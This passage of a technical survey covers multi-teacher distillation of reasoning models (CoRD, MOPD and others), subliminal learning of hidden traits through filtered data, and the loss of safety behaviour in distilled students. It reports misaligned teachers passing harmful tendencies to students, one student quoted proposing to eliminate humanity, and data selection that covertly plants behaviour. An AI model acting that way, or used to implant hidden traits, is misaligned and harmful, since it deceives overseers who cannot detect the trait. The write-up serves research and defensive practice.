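The consensus score helps screen out one teacher's isolated mistake, but it can't detect mistakes that the teachers share. It also reduces the weight of a correct solution that differs from the rest, which is a drawback for anyone who pools teachers for variety. COMPACT takes a lot of compute, because it needs all 40,000 traces in the example above and the student has to process four traces per problem on every pass through the data.

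Lei and colleagues instead use routing to decide which students should learn from each trace. Their method, QR-Distill, trains two students at once on the Gemini 1.5 Pro traces described earlier, which use styles such as working backwards or writing pseudocode. A small network assigns each trace that passes the filter to the Mistral student, the Gemma student, both or neither. A penalty term discourages the network from sending everything to both students or nothing to either. The students also learn from each other by aligning their internal representations of the traces.

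QR-Distill beat the best earlier method by an average of 2.5 points for Mistral and 5.3 for Gemma across five tests, but the routing may have contributed little. On the three tests in the ablation, Mistral averaged 69.8 with routing and 70.0 without it. Gemma averaged 69.6 with routing and 61.2 without it, but most of that difference comes from the one test mentioned earlier, where Gemma without routing scored 30.2, below its untrained score of 37.9. On the other two tests, routing raised Gemma's scores by 2.9 and 1.2 points.

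### Writing one trace together

Merging finished traces produced bad training data in the experiment by Yun and colleagues described earlier. Their own method, CoRD, combines the teachers while the trace is still being written.

1. Each teacher reads the problem and the trace so far, then proposes the next step. A shared prompt makes all the teachers mark their steps in the same way.
2. A judge model, QwQ-32B, reads each extended trace and calculates how probable it now finds the known correct answer.
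3. CoRD keeps the four extended traces with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. The process repeats until the reasoning ends. The teacher that wrote the last step also writes the answer.

Keeping several partial traces is called beam search. Three teachers and four partial traces give 12 proposals at every step. AMPO uses the same score to choose guides during reinforcement learning, except that it calculates the score with the student.

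Yun and colleagues compared CoRD with their method of selecting among whole traces, described earlier, using the same score and the same two sets of teachers. The three different teachers were QwQ-32B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. The table shows the average score of three students on AIME 2024 and 2025, which was 55.5 before training.

| Method | QwQ-32B at three temperatures | Three different teachers |
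|---|---|---|
| Selecting a whole trace | 60.0 | 59.8 |
| Writing step by step (CoRD) | 62.4 | 65.6 |

Using different teachers added 3.1 points when the teachers built on each other's steps, although it had not helped with whole traces. All three students gained from this on both tests. The largest student, with 32 billion parameters, scored 79.6 and 70.2 on the two years of AIME, slightly above its best teacher's 78.9 and 67.9.

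QwQ-32B and the R1-distilled Qwen model supplied most of the early steps, while Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus supplied more of the late ones. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus was the worst teacher for every student in Yang and colleagues' study, so a model whose complete traces suit students badly may still write useful steps. The jointly written traces gave the best results even though they switch between models repeatedly, which is where one would expect a clash of styles to do the most damage. The shared step format may have helped.

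CoRD took 289 seconds per problem on four H200 processors, compared with 168 for selecting among 12 whole traces. When Yun and colleagues doubled the number of whole traces, selection took 337 seconds and the largest student scored 74.6 and 63.8, still below its scores with CoRD.

The choice of judge had a larger effect than the choice of teachers. When the R1-distilled Qwen model replaced QwQ-32B as judge, the largest student scored 68.5 and 53.2, below its scores of 71.6 and 53.8 before training. A developer should therefore test the judge on a small batch before generating a full dataset.

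Like an answer filter, CoRD can accept unsound reasoning, because it gives a high score to steps that make the correct answer more probable. It also needs teachers that can continue another model's unfinished reasoning, which in practice means open models. The main experiment used only 817 problems, and nobody has yet shown that the advantage holds with hundreds of thousands.

### Having the teachers grade the student's attempts

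In multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), the student generates the traces and the teachers score them token by token. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model being trained.

1. The developer makes several copies of one model and trains each into a specialist in one subject, usually with reinforcement learning.
2. The student, often another copy of the same model, attempts a problem.
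3. The specialist in that subject reads the attempt and calculates the probability that it would have given to each token.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the specialist gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the specialist gave it a lower one.

For a student with weights θ and a specialist *k*, the grade for token *t* is

$$A_t = \log\frac{p_k(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

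If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the specialist would have given it 0.9, the grade is +0.59. If the specialist would have given it 0.05, the grade is −2.30. Over many attempts, these grades pull the student's predictions towards the specialist's. Some developers compare the probabilities of every possible next token instead of only the one the student wrote, which gives the student more information but takes more memory.

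After training on pooled traces, a student's small departures from them can build up as it writes. MOPD avoids this by correcting the student's own text, including its mistakes. The grades don't require an answer key, although *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi's account of the first large model built this way, combines them with rewards for correct answers by default.

The disadvantage is that a specialist's grades only make the student's existing ideas more or less likely, whereas a trace can introduce a method that the student never tries. One comparison of MOPD, model merging and reinforcement learning on mixed subjects found that all three improved single-attempt accuracy, but none measurably widened the range of problems that the model could solve. Pooled traces are therefore still the better choice for a developer who wants more varied solutions.

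### Who uses it, and how well it works

Xiaomi published its report in January 2026, and the method spread quickly. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models that have used it since. The RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, part of Lambert's teaching material, lists more than ten teachers each for DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with seven specialist teachers, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) one with twelve.

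Xiaomi's results show where the method works and where it doesn't. SWE-bench Verified tests software repairs, and BrowseComp tests research on the web.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |
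| BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student beat its best teacher on 8 of 12 tests, usually by less than a point. But it closed less than a third of the gap on BrowseComp and became worse at creative writing, so Xiaomi's claim that MOPD preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain is too strong. *P$^2$-MOPD* (2026) also found uneven results with ordinary MOPD, where the student gained less than half of the specialist's advantage in its worst subject. Mixing the specialists' weights into the student during training raised that to nearly 90%.

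### Why the teachers usually come from one model

The grades compare the teacher's and student's probabilities for the same tokens, so the two models need compatible vocabularies. Models from different families may split the same sentence into different tokens, which leaves no simple way to compare their probabilities. Copies of one model avoid this problem, and a developer can also average their weights to give the student a better starting point.

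Another reason is that reinforcement learning on many subjects at once is hard to balance, because improving a model in one subject can make it worse in another. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives this as its reason for training specialists separately and combining them with MOPD. Separate training also lets different teams work in parallel.

Unlike the pooled models in earlier sections, these specialists differ mainly in what they are good at, and each problem normally goes to only one of them. The student therefore gains skills in several subjects but doesn't get several models' solutions to the same problem. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) instead has other specialists assess the same attempt and uses their agreement to adjust the grades. But adding graders doesn't always help. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that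 could leave the student worse than it started when it accepted every teacher's guidance without checks.

If each attempt goes to only one specialist, adding specialists doesn't increase the computation needed for grading. The specialists don't write any traces at this stage. In KMed-31B's run, the student made 512 attempts in each of 100 rounds, or 51,200 in all, and one specialist read each attempt. Training the specialists takes more computation than the grading. The Solar developers also couldn't fit twelve 250-billion-parameter teachers in their processors' memory at once, so they swapped them in one at a time.

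It isn't clear that MOPD is better than training on the specialists' traces. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the method in full, found that it beat such training with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. But according to Chang and colleagues, a study by Xie and others in October 2026 found that training on traces did just as well once its settings were well tuned. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites the same study for a narrower conclusion, that filtered traces can recover most of the gain when the specialists stay close to the student. Specialists from one model usually do, so a developer who has them should try training on traces first, since it is simpler. Filtered traces also don't require a shared vocabulary, which is an advantage when the teachers come from other model families.

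Chang and colleagues found that the student's starting point mattered more than the details of MOPD. They used five specialists in tasks that combine images and text. The best specialist scores in each subject averaged 70.9. A student that started from the average of the specialists' weights scored 67.6 before any MOPD and 69.8 after 50 rounds, while the original model reached 66.5 after the same number of rounds.

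### Which method suits which case

The last column assumes 10,000 problems and four teachers.

| Method | When it suits | What the teachers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| One well-chosen teacher | The default, and the standard that the other methods have to beat | Write 10,000 traces |
| Best trace per problem, by rank-surprisal ratio | The traces already exist, or several students will share them | Write 40,000 traces |
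| Routing before generation (PerSyn) | There are many problems and only one or two students | Write 17,500 to 20,000 traces |
| Weighting during training (COMPACT) | The student must keep its other abilities, and there is computing power to spare | Write 40,000 traces |
| Routing traces between students (QR-Distill) | Two students train together, although the benefit of the routing is doubtful | Write several traces per problem, in different styles |
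| Joint writing (CoRD) | There are a few hard problems with known answers, open teachers and a strong judge | Propose 16 candidate steps at each point in every trace |
| Grading the student's attempts (MOPD) | The teachers are specialists from the student's own model, and the aim is to combine their skills | Write no traces, but read every attempt |

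## Hidden traits that pass through filtered traces

A student can pick up a teacher's preferences or harmful tendencies from traces that never mention them, an effect called subliminal learning. Checking the answers and screening the text doesn't reliably prevent it. The effect is strongest when the student and teacher started from the same weights, and mixing in data from an unrelated model usually weakens it.

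### From lists of numbers to reasoning traces

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the effect with lists of numbers. Nature published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The experiments have four steps.

1. Give a model a trait, either through its instructions (for example, to love owls) or by fine-tuning. This model is the teacher.
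2. Have the teacher write something unrelated, such as the next few numbers in a sequence.
3. Discard any output that refers to the trait or breaks a strict format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, without the instructions, and test it for the trait.

GPT-4.1 students trained on the teacher's number lists named its favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students of a teacher with no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

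Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student this way. Researchers call a model misaligned if, among other things, it gives harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions. Students trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher became misaligned too, even after Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* quotes a student model that proposed ending suffering by eliminating humanity when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

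In the experiment closest to ordinary distillation, the teacher was a model that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on insecure code, and it wrote reasoning traces for mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues trained a student only on traces that reached the correct answer and contained no sign of misalignment. They trained control students on traces from several aligned teachers. The misaligned teacher's student gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions and the control students did not, so training on mathematical reasoning was not itself the cause.

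Cloud and colleagues also tried to find the traits in their datasets, but none of their methods worked reliably. They asked language models to classify the data, gave models examples to learn from, and read many examples themselves.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, measured how much misalignment passes through mathematics. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad medical or sports advice or critiques, then used them as teachers for fresh copies. A judge model removed any misaligned text the teachers wrote. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from students trained on general requests or on problems from MATH. The untrained model's rate was 6.7% and the teachers' averaged 83.3%.

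| What the student learned from | General requests | MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text, by ordinary fine-tuning | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| The teacher's probabilities for every possible next token in that text | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| The teacher's grades for the student's own text | 67.2 | 24.5 |

Mathematics passed on much less misalignment than general requests did, although the MATH set had more than six times as many examples. Mathematics probably gives a misaligned teacher fewer chances to write anything an aligned one wouldn't. The comparison with the untrained model doesn't rule out some effect of the fine-tuning itself. However, an aligned teacher realigned misaligned students with every kind of data that Askin and colleagues tried, so training on mathematics is unlikely to explain most of the rise in misalignment. Their MATH solutions had at most 1,024 tokens, so the rates for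 long reasoning traces could differ.

The setup in the last row resembles MOPD, in which specialist teachers grade the student's own attempts, and the misalignment still passed to the student. In a separate test on general requests, removing misaligned attempts before each update made almost no difference (39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without for the Llama student). Because MOPD specialists usually share the student's starting weights, a specialist's harmful tendency could reach the student even though the specialist wrote none of the text.

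### Why the starting weights matter

Number lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher transferred its traits to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a Qwen2.5 student. Transfer also failed between most pairs of different GPT models, except GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues think developed from the same checkpoint. The Nature paper states the condition for transfer slightly more broadly, as a teacher and student whose base models are the same or "behaviourally matched".

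Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If a student starts with the weights its teacher had before acquiring a trait, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any input, can't move the student away from the teacher on that trait.

A simple version of the argument uses squared error. Let $\Delta_T$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On an input *x*, this changes the teacher's output by about $J_x\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J_x$ records how strongly each weight affects each part of the output. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by

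$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J_x^{\top} J_x\, \Delta_T$$

To compare the directions of the two changes, multiply them together:

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J_x \Delta_T\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

The result is never negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher acquired its trait through a gradient step that lowered some loss, a small student step also lowers that loss or leaves it about the same.

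A toy model with two weights, both starting at 0, shows how this can happen. Its output on number questions is $w_1 + w_2$, and its fondness for owls is $w_2$. Training the teacher to like owls raises $w_2$ to 0.1, which also raises its output on number questions to 0.1. Training a student to match that output raises both of its weights equally, to 0.05. The student now has half the teacher's fondness for owls without having seen a question about owls. If an unrelated model's fondness for owls depended on $w_1 - w_2$ instead, the same training would leave that fondness at 0.

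Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small image classifier. A student learned to recognize handwritten digits by imitating a teacher, although its training included no images of digits and none of the outputs that represent digits.

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and it covers only a single small step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed a digit classifier through many training steps. The gradient for imitating the teacher stayed weakly aligned with the gradient for the trait throughout, and this alignment helped the student acquire the trait. Liminal training, a proposed countermeasure, reduced the alignment but didn't stop the transfer.

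Fine-tuning on traces also differs from the theorem's setting in that the student sees only the tokens the teacher wrote, not the probabilities behind them. It isn't obvious that so little information would be enough to pass on a hidden trait.

### Which tokens carry the trait

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced the effect to a small share of the tokens. They took text from a teacher with one bias, such as a preference for cats, and checked what teachers with other biases would have written at each point. The teachers differed on roughly 5% to 18% of the tokens, which the researchers call divergence tokens. The student still acquired the bias when they computed the loss only on divergence tokens, but acquired little or none of it when they computed the loss only on the other tokens.

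In a reasoning trace, a divergence token might be a choice of wording. In the odd-numbers problem, one teacher might write "so the sum is 2500", and a teacher with a different trait might write "which gives 2500". An answer filter would keep both, and a judge would have no reason to prefer either. Askin and colleagues suggest that mathematics passes on less misalignment because it contains fewer divergence tokens.

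Schrodi and colleagues also tested other explanations. One was token entanglement, the idea that raising the probability of a particular number also raises that of a particular animal. Another was that a student can reconstruct the teacher's probabilities from a large enough sample of its output. They found that the effect can occur without either, and that fine-tuning a single early layer of the student is enough to produce it.

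### What the student learns from those tokens

As a model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student learns to shift its activations in the same direction as the teacher. For a teacher that has its trait from an instruction, they define this direction as

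$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[h(\text{trait instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\bigr]$$

where *h* is the model's activations and the average runs over many prompts *x*. They measured the student's direction in a similar way, by comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning. The two directions became closely aligned during training. Adding and removing them gave stronger evidence:

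- With the teacher's direction removed while it wrote the number lists, its students acquired almost none of the trait, although the instruction was still in place.
- With the direction added and no instruction, the lists did pass on the trait.
- Undoing the shift along the student's own direction removed more than half of its acquired preference.
- Adding the student's direction to the untrained model produced the preference without any fine-tuning.

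This account also explains why some traits don't pass. For four of the 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the direction to Qwen2.5-7B didn't make the model favour the animal, and students didn't learn to favour it either. Across all 16, the effect of adding the direction correlated at 0.75 with the student's preference after training.

Different models represent the same idea with different directions, which would explain why traits usually fail to transfer between them. When Blank and colleagues added a trait's direction to a Qwen model, the model became better at predicting number lists from a Qwen teacher with that trait. When they added an OLMo model's own direction for the trait, it became worse at predicting Qwen's lists. But for two closely related models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, adding the direction made each better at predicting the other's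 lists. Traits may therefore pass between a chat model and a reasoning model built from the same base, though this test measured prediction, not the behaviour of a trained student.

Adding the direction to the untrained Qwen model didn't fully reproduce the preference for cats, so the direction doesn't account for the whole effect. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They conclude that features of the weights with no meaning of their own play a crucial role, which fits the finding that the signal is specific to one model.

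### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Most experiments with open models used LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. If $W_0$ is a matrix of original weights, the new matrix is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where *B* and *A* are narrow matrices, *r* is their rank and α sets the size of the addition. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries, but at rank 8 LoRA trains only 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

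Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and absent when they trained all the weights. The best rank varied with the trait, from 8 for cats to 64 for eagles. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning in three models. If this held generally, developers who train all of a student's weights would run little risk of passing hidden traits to it.

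Later experiments with the same Qwen model showed that the result depends on the training settings. Both earlier studies had used about 10,000 number lists. With that many, low ranks passed on the trait once the researchers tuned the learning rate, while high ranks and full fine-tuning failed at every learning rate. With 250,000 lists, every rank passed it on, and full fine-tuning came close as the number of lists rose to a million. Repeating lists did not make up for having fewer of them, as 40 passes over 10,000 worked less well than two passes over 25,800.

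Full fine-tuning therefore offers no reliable protection, particularly because large distillation datasets, such as DeepSeek's and Tian and colleagues', are this size. It is uncertain whether the same holds for reasoning traces. Cloud and colleagues' trace experiment can't settle this because they fine-tuned their GPT models through OpenAI's service, which doesn't disclose its method.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) give another reason not to treat a failed transfer as evidence that the data contains no hidden signal in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They built a tool that can recover a teacher's instruction from its number lists, and it sometimes worked on lists that had not changed the student at all. Some of these failed transfers succeeded when they changed how they trained the student, for example by training only the part that represents individual tokens.

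### Traits that appear only under the right prompt

Nief and colleagues also showed that the effect depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. They fine-tuned students on number lists from a wolf-loving teacher under one system prompt, then asked the students for their favourite animal under the same prompt or a different one. The table gives the percentage of answers at rank 32 that mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

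| System prompt in training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

The large effects all occur where the training and test prompts match. The researchers recovered most of the effect by switching on the LoRA addition only while the model processed the word "Qwen". They call subliminal learning fragile for this reason, but the results also mean that a test with the wrong prompt can miss a strong preference.

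Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, found the same problem while studying how long a trait lasts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had it write number lists. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists, had it write lists for the next copy, and continued this way for ten generations. At each generation, they counted answers that mentioned owls and measured how far the model's activations had shifted in the owl-loving teachers' direction. The table covers three such chains.

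| Generation | Answers mentioning owls | Internal shift, relative to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 71–80% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 56–58% |

The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Most of the loss came at the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. Over the next nine steps, the rate of owl answers fell by an average of about 10% of its value per generation, and the decline slowed. The internal shift roughly followed a power law, in which each doubling of the number of generations reduced the shift by about 7%. If that continued, the shift would still be at 45% of the teacher's level after 100 generations, but this extrapolates far beyond the data.

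When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation students didn't mention owls in any of 180 answers, but the internal shift was still there on every test prompt, at 26% to 29% of the teachers' level. Adding a student's internal shift to the original model, again with no system prompt, made it mention owls in 19% of answers.

Ordinary sampling can also hide a trait during training. In one of the later full fine-tuning experiments, the student's probability of naming a cat rose steadily from the start, but its sampled answers barely changed for the first thousand steps. Common sampling methods never choose very improbable tokens, so a preference can grow for some time before it appears in sampled answers.

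The three chains probably overstate how well traits last. Vo and colleagues chose two of them because an unusually large share of the teacher's lists passed the format filter. Across eight teachers that all mentioned owls in every test answer, that share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In another chain, few lists passed, and the trait died out.

Every generation also started from the same weights, which is often not true of commercial chains. Most of Nemotron 3 Super's teachers, for example, had different starting weights from its own. Traits that depend on shared weights should mostly not pass between such models. They are more likely to last when one developer builds a series of models from a single base and trains each on the output of the one before.

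### What mixing teachers does

Schrodi and colleagues ran the only direct test of pooling, mixing data from a Qwen teacher and a Gemma teacher that had the same hidden bias. They found that mixing usually weakened the transfer. If any model could learn the bias from the text, the mixture should have transferred it about as well as either teacher's data alone. The result suggests instead that a student learns the bias mainly from the data of the teacher it is related to.

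Dilution may explain part of the drop in transfer. Hu and colleagues varied the share of biased lists in a fixed set of 10,000 examples and found that transfer grew with that share. To test whether using different teachers also reduces transfer, a developer could replace the Gemma lists with the same number from an unbiased Qwen model. If transfer fell by the same amount, the variety of teachers would have added no protection beyond dilution.

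The finding is encouraging for developers who pool traces from several families, but it covers only two teachers and text much simpler than reasoning traces. Vo and colleagues say that whether traits survive mixing is an open question. They note that traits from several sources could dilute, interfere with or reinforce one another.

Reinforcement is most plausible when the teachers share a base. If four teachers are all built on the student's base, the pool may have no unrelated data to weaken the transfer. If all four acquired the same tendency, perhaps because they learned from the same earlier model, the pool could pass it on about as well as a single teacher would. A shared brand name doesn't reliably indicate a shared base. Qwen3 models of different sizes have different weights, while two companies' models can both descend from one open base. Developers therefore need to check each teacher's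 base model, not just its family.

If the teachers are labelled, as in Wu and colleagues' work, a trait from one teacher might appear mainly under that teacher's label, since traits can depend on the system prompt. This would limit the trait's reach, but a test that used only the other labels would miss it.

Paraphrasing the prompts is an easy precaution. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* reports that it was usually enough to suppress the transfer of hidden traits. This has yet to be tested on long reasoning traces, where the prompt is a tiny part of the text.

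### Transfer between model families

Some traits pass between unrelated models when the training text is ordinary language. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes using normal-looking text to transfer positive sentiment about subjects such as Catholicism, New York City and Ronald Reagan from one model family to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) note that associations with the subject remained in that text despite filtering. Any model that understands the language could learn from such associations, so this transfer doesn't need shared weights. It may also be easier to detect.

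Gisler and colleagues tried to rule out that possibility as far as they could. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, had it paraphrase sentences that had nothing to do with animals, and kept only the faithful paraphrases. They then trained a second copy of the model on these paraphrases. Its preference for dolphins was 19.1 percentage points higher than that of a student trained by a neutral teacher, and its preference for eagles was 11.1 points higher. The gains for elephants and wolves were under 3 points each, and the gain for owls was not statistically significant. When the sentences insulted the animal, the gains were almost the same, at 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Teacher and student were the same model, so this experiment doesn't show transfer between model families.

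When developers rewrite their pool of traces in one style, the model that does the rewriting becomes, in effect, a teacher for every trace. If that model shares the student's base model, its hidden traits could pass to the student more easily, undoing some of the protection from mixing traces from several models.

Selecting data can have hidden effects as well. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) worked with ordinary preference datasets, which pair a better and a worse response to each prompt. They used a model to choose examples that leaned very slightly towards some behaviour. Students trained on these examples took on the behaviour, and some replied in a language that didn't appear in the data. They also report that the same selection worked on models with different architectures.

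Their explanation is that many tiny biases in the examples add up. Suppose each example randomly pushes the student one unit towards or away from a behaviour. Over 10,000 examples, the pushes mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 100 units in one direction or the other. If selection gives the examples an average push of 0.1 units in one direction, the total is about 1,000 units, even though no single example would look unusual.

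A model judge that filters a pool of traces also selects data, so in principle it could add a leaning that none of the teachers has. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect the effect to be weaker in ordinary fine-tuning data, where the examples are often less varied. They also chose their examples deliberately, and an ordinary judge would be unlikely to select so consistently by accident.

Other research from 2026 found that traits can transfer between models despite filtering, and that the strength of the transfer tracked the affected share of the data, not the number of affected examples. If the same is true of reasoning traces, adding teachers should weaken the transfer even though it removes no affected traces. Suppose four teachers each write one trace for each of 1,000 problems, and one teacher has an unwanted trait. The pool contains the same 1,000 affected traces as that teacher's dataset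 alone, but they make up 25% of the traces instead of 100%. Some of this benefit can be lost if the affected teacher writes longer traces. If it averages 12,000 tokens per trace and the others 4,000, it supplies half the tokens.

### When the best-fitting teacher is a relative

A teacher that shares the student's base may suit it best and also pass on more hidden traits than other teachers would. Of the three teachers that Tian and colleagues compared, AM-Thinking-v1 was the best and the only one that shared the student's base. Subliminal learning is also strongest when the teacher and student start from the same weights. The link is an inference from separate experiments, since none of these studies tested both teachers' fit and hidden traits.

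Choosing traces by the rank-surprisal ratio might have a similar drawback. The ratio favours tokens that are improbable but still highly ranked. Some divergence tokens are probably of this kind, because a slight bias is most likely to change which token is chosen when two continuations are almost equally likely. Selecting by the ratio could therefore keep more of the tokens that carry a trait, though nobody has measured this.

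The two kinds of closeness don't always go together. For example, Yang and colleagues' LLaMA student did best with a Qwen teacher. When two candidate teachers fit about equally well, the one with a different base is the safer choice. If the related teacher is clearly better, the developer should test it for unwanted traits before collecting its traces, because filtering the traces may not remove those traits.

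## Which values and safety habits the student inherits

Students don't reliably inherit a teacher's safeguards along with its skills. Students trained on reasoning traces often refuse fewer harmful requests than comparable chat models. This seems to come more from safety training that the student lost or never had than from bad behaviour in the teacher's text. Unlike traits that pass through unrelated text, these changes are usually visible if someone tests the student with the right prompts.

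### Copying, forgetting and falling back

A student can copy a bad habit from the teacher's text. Fine-tuning can also make the student forget its earlier safety training by changing the weights that training relied on. Or the student can show a tendency it already had, in a situation the new training didn't cover. Giving the same prompts to the teacher and to the student before fine-tuning helps tell these causes apart.

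| Likely cause | Teacher's answers | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Forgetting | Good | Good | Bad |
| Falling back | Good | Bad | Bad |

In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to judge whether a question about social groups calls for treating them differently. For example, a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic to run its religious education, but a software company may not choose engineers by ethnicity. The teacher model, DeepSeek-Chat, received the correct judgement and wrote a short explanation of it.

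Training raised the student's accuracy from 39.0% to 68.2%, but its explanations became more harmful on 435 of 1,624 test questions (26.8%). In the diocese example, the student gave the right answer but added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. The teacher's own explanations had such faults on only 2.0% of prompts, so copying the teacher can't account for most of the harm. In 160 of the 435 cases, the student's explanation had been safe before training, which suggests forgetting. In the other 275, training made an existing problem worse, which looks more like the student falling back on old habits.

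DeepSeek-Chat was also the main judge of harm, so the 2.0% may be too low if it overlooked its own faults. Further training on safer explanations reduced the 435 cases to 119, but these explanations were for the same questions, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

### What changed in DeepSeek-R1's students

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (June 2026), Kini, Reddy and colleagues compared three ways of making a reasoning model: distillation, fine-tuning on a small set of traces, and reinforcement learning. The distilled models, which had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, were four of the students that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. They compared these with ordinary chat models from the Qwen and Llama families.

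Their chat-model averages for toxicity and moral judgement can be misleading because they include a fifth model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, that has no distilled counterpart. The third column below averages only the four chat models that match R1's students in size and family. All results use neutral system prompts.

| Test | Chat models, as reported | Four matching chat models | R1's students |
|---|---|---|---|
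| Stereotyped responses | 4.91% | 4.5% | 10.50% |
| Toxicity score | 17.72 | 20.0 | 20.28 |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.14% | 53.4% | 52.49% |
| Moral questions refused | 0.52% | 0.65% | 32.00% |

The small rise in toxicity and the fall in correct moral judgements both almost disappear when the students are compared with their matching chat models. The doubling of stereotyping comes almost entirely from the smallest student, which gave stereotyped responses 39% of the time, compared with 16% for its matching chat model. The other three students gave them 2%, 1% and 0% of the time. In the test, models agree or disagree with statements such as "Rich people are smelly", so a weak model that agrees too readily would do badly.

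The refusals are harder to interpret. All four students appeared to refuse many simple moral questions, but the test accepted only "wrong" or "not wrong" as answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from the small-scale fine-tuning group appeared to refuse all of these questions, which suggests that some of the refusals were answers in the wrong format.

R1's students were better at protecting privacy than the chat models. Kini and colleagues put people's email addresses and other personal details into a conversation and then asked for them. After three examples of refusing such requests, the students disclosed the details 5.12% of the time and the chat models 22.36%. After three examples of disclosing them, the figures were 49.70% and 96.53%. Without examples, both groups disclosed them more than 80% of the time. The students declined 8.15% of questions about events after their training data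 ended, compared with 24.52% for the chat models, so they more often guessed at answers they couldn't have known.

The distilled models fell furthest behind the chat models in refusing harmful requests. On one set of such prompts, they had a safety score of 20%, compared with 80% for the chat models. They are unlikely to have forgotten safety training, because DeepSeek built these four students from base or mathematics models that probably had little of it, not from the chat models in the comparison.

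The small-scale fine-tuning group's models offer a better test of forgetting because they started as Qwen chat models, which their developers then trained on about 1,000 of R1's traces. In a comparison limited to matching models, the toxicity score rose from 24.0 to 41.9. Telling the models not to write anything toxic lowered the chat models' score by about 5 points but the fine-tuned models' score by only 1. The fine-tuned models may have partly lost the ability to follow instructions in general, which would weaken any safeguard that depends on a system prompt.

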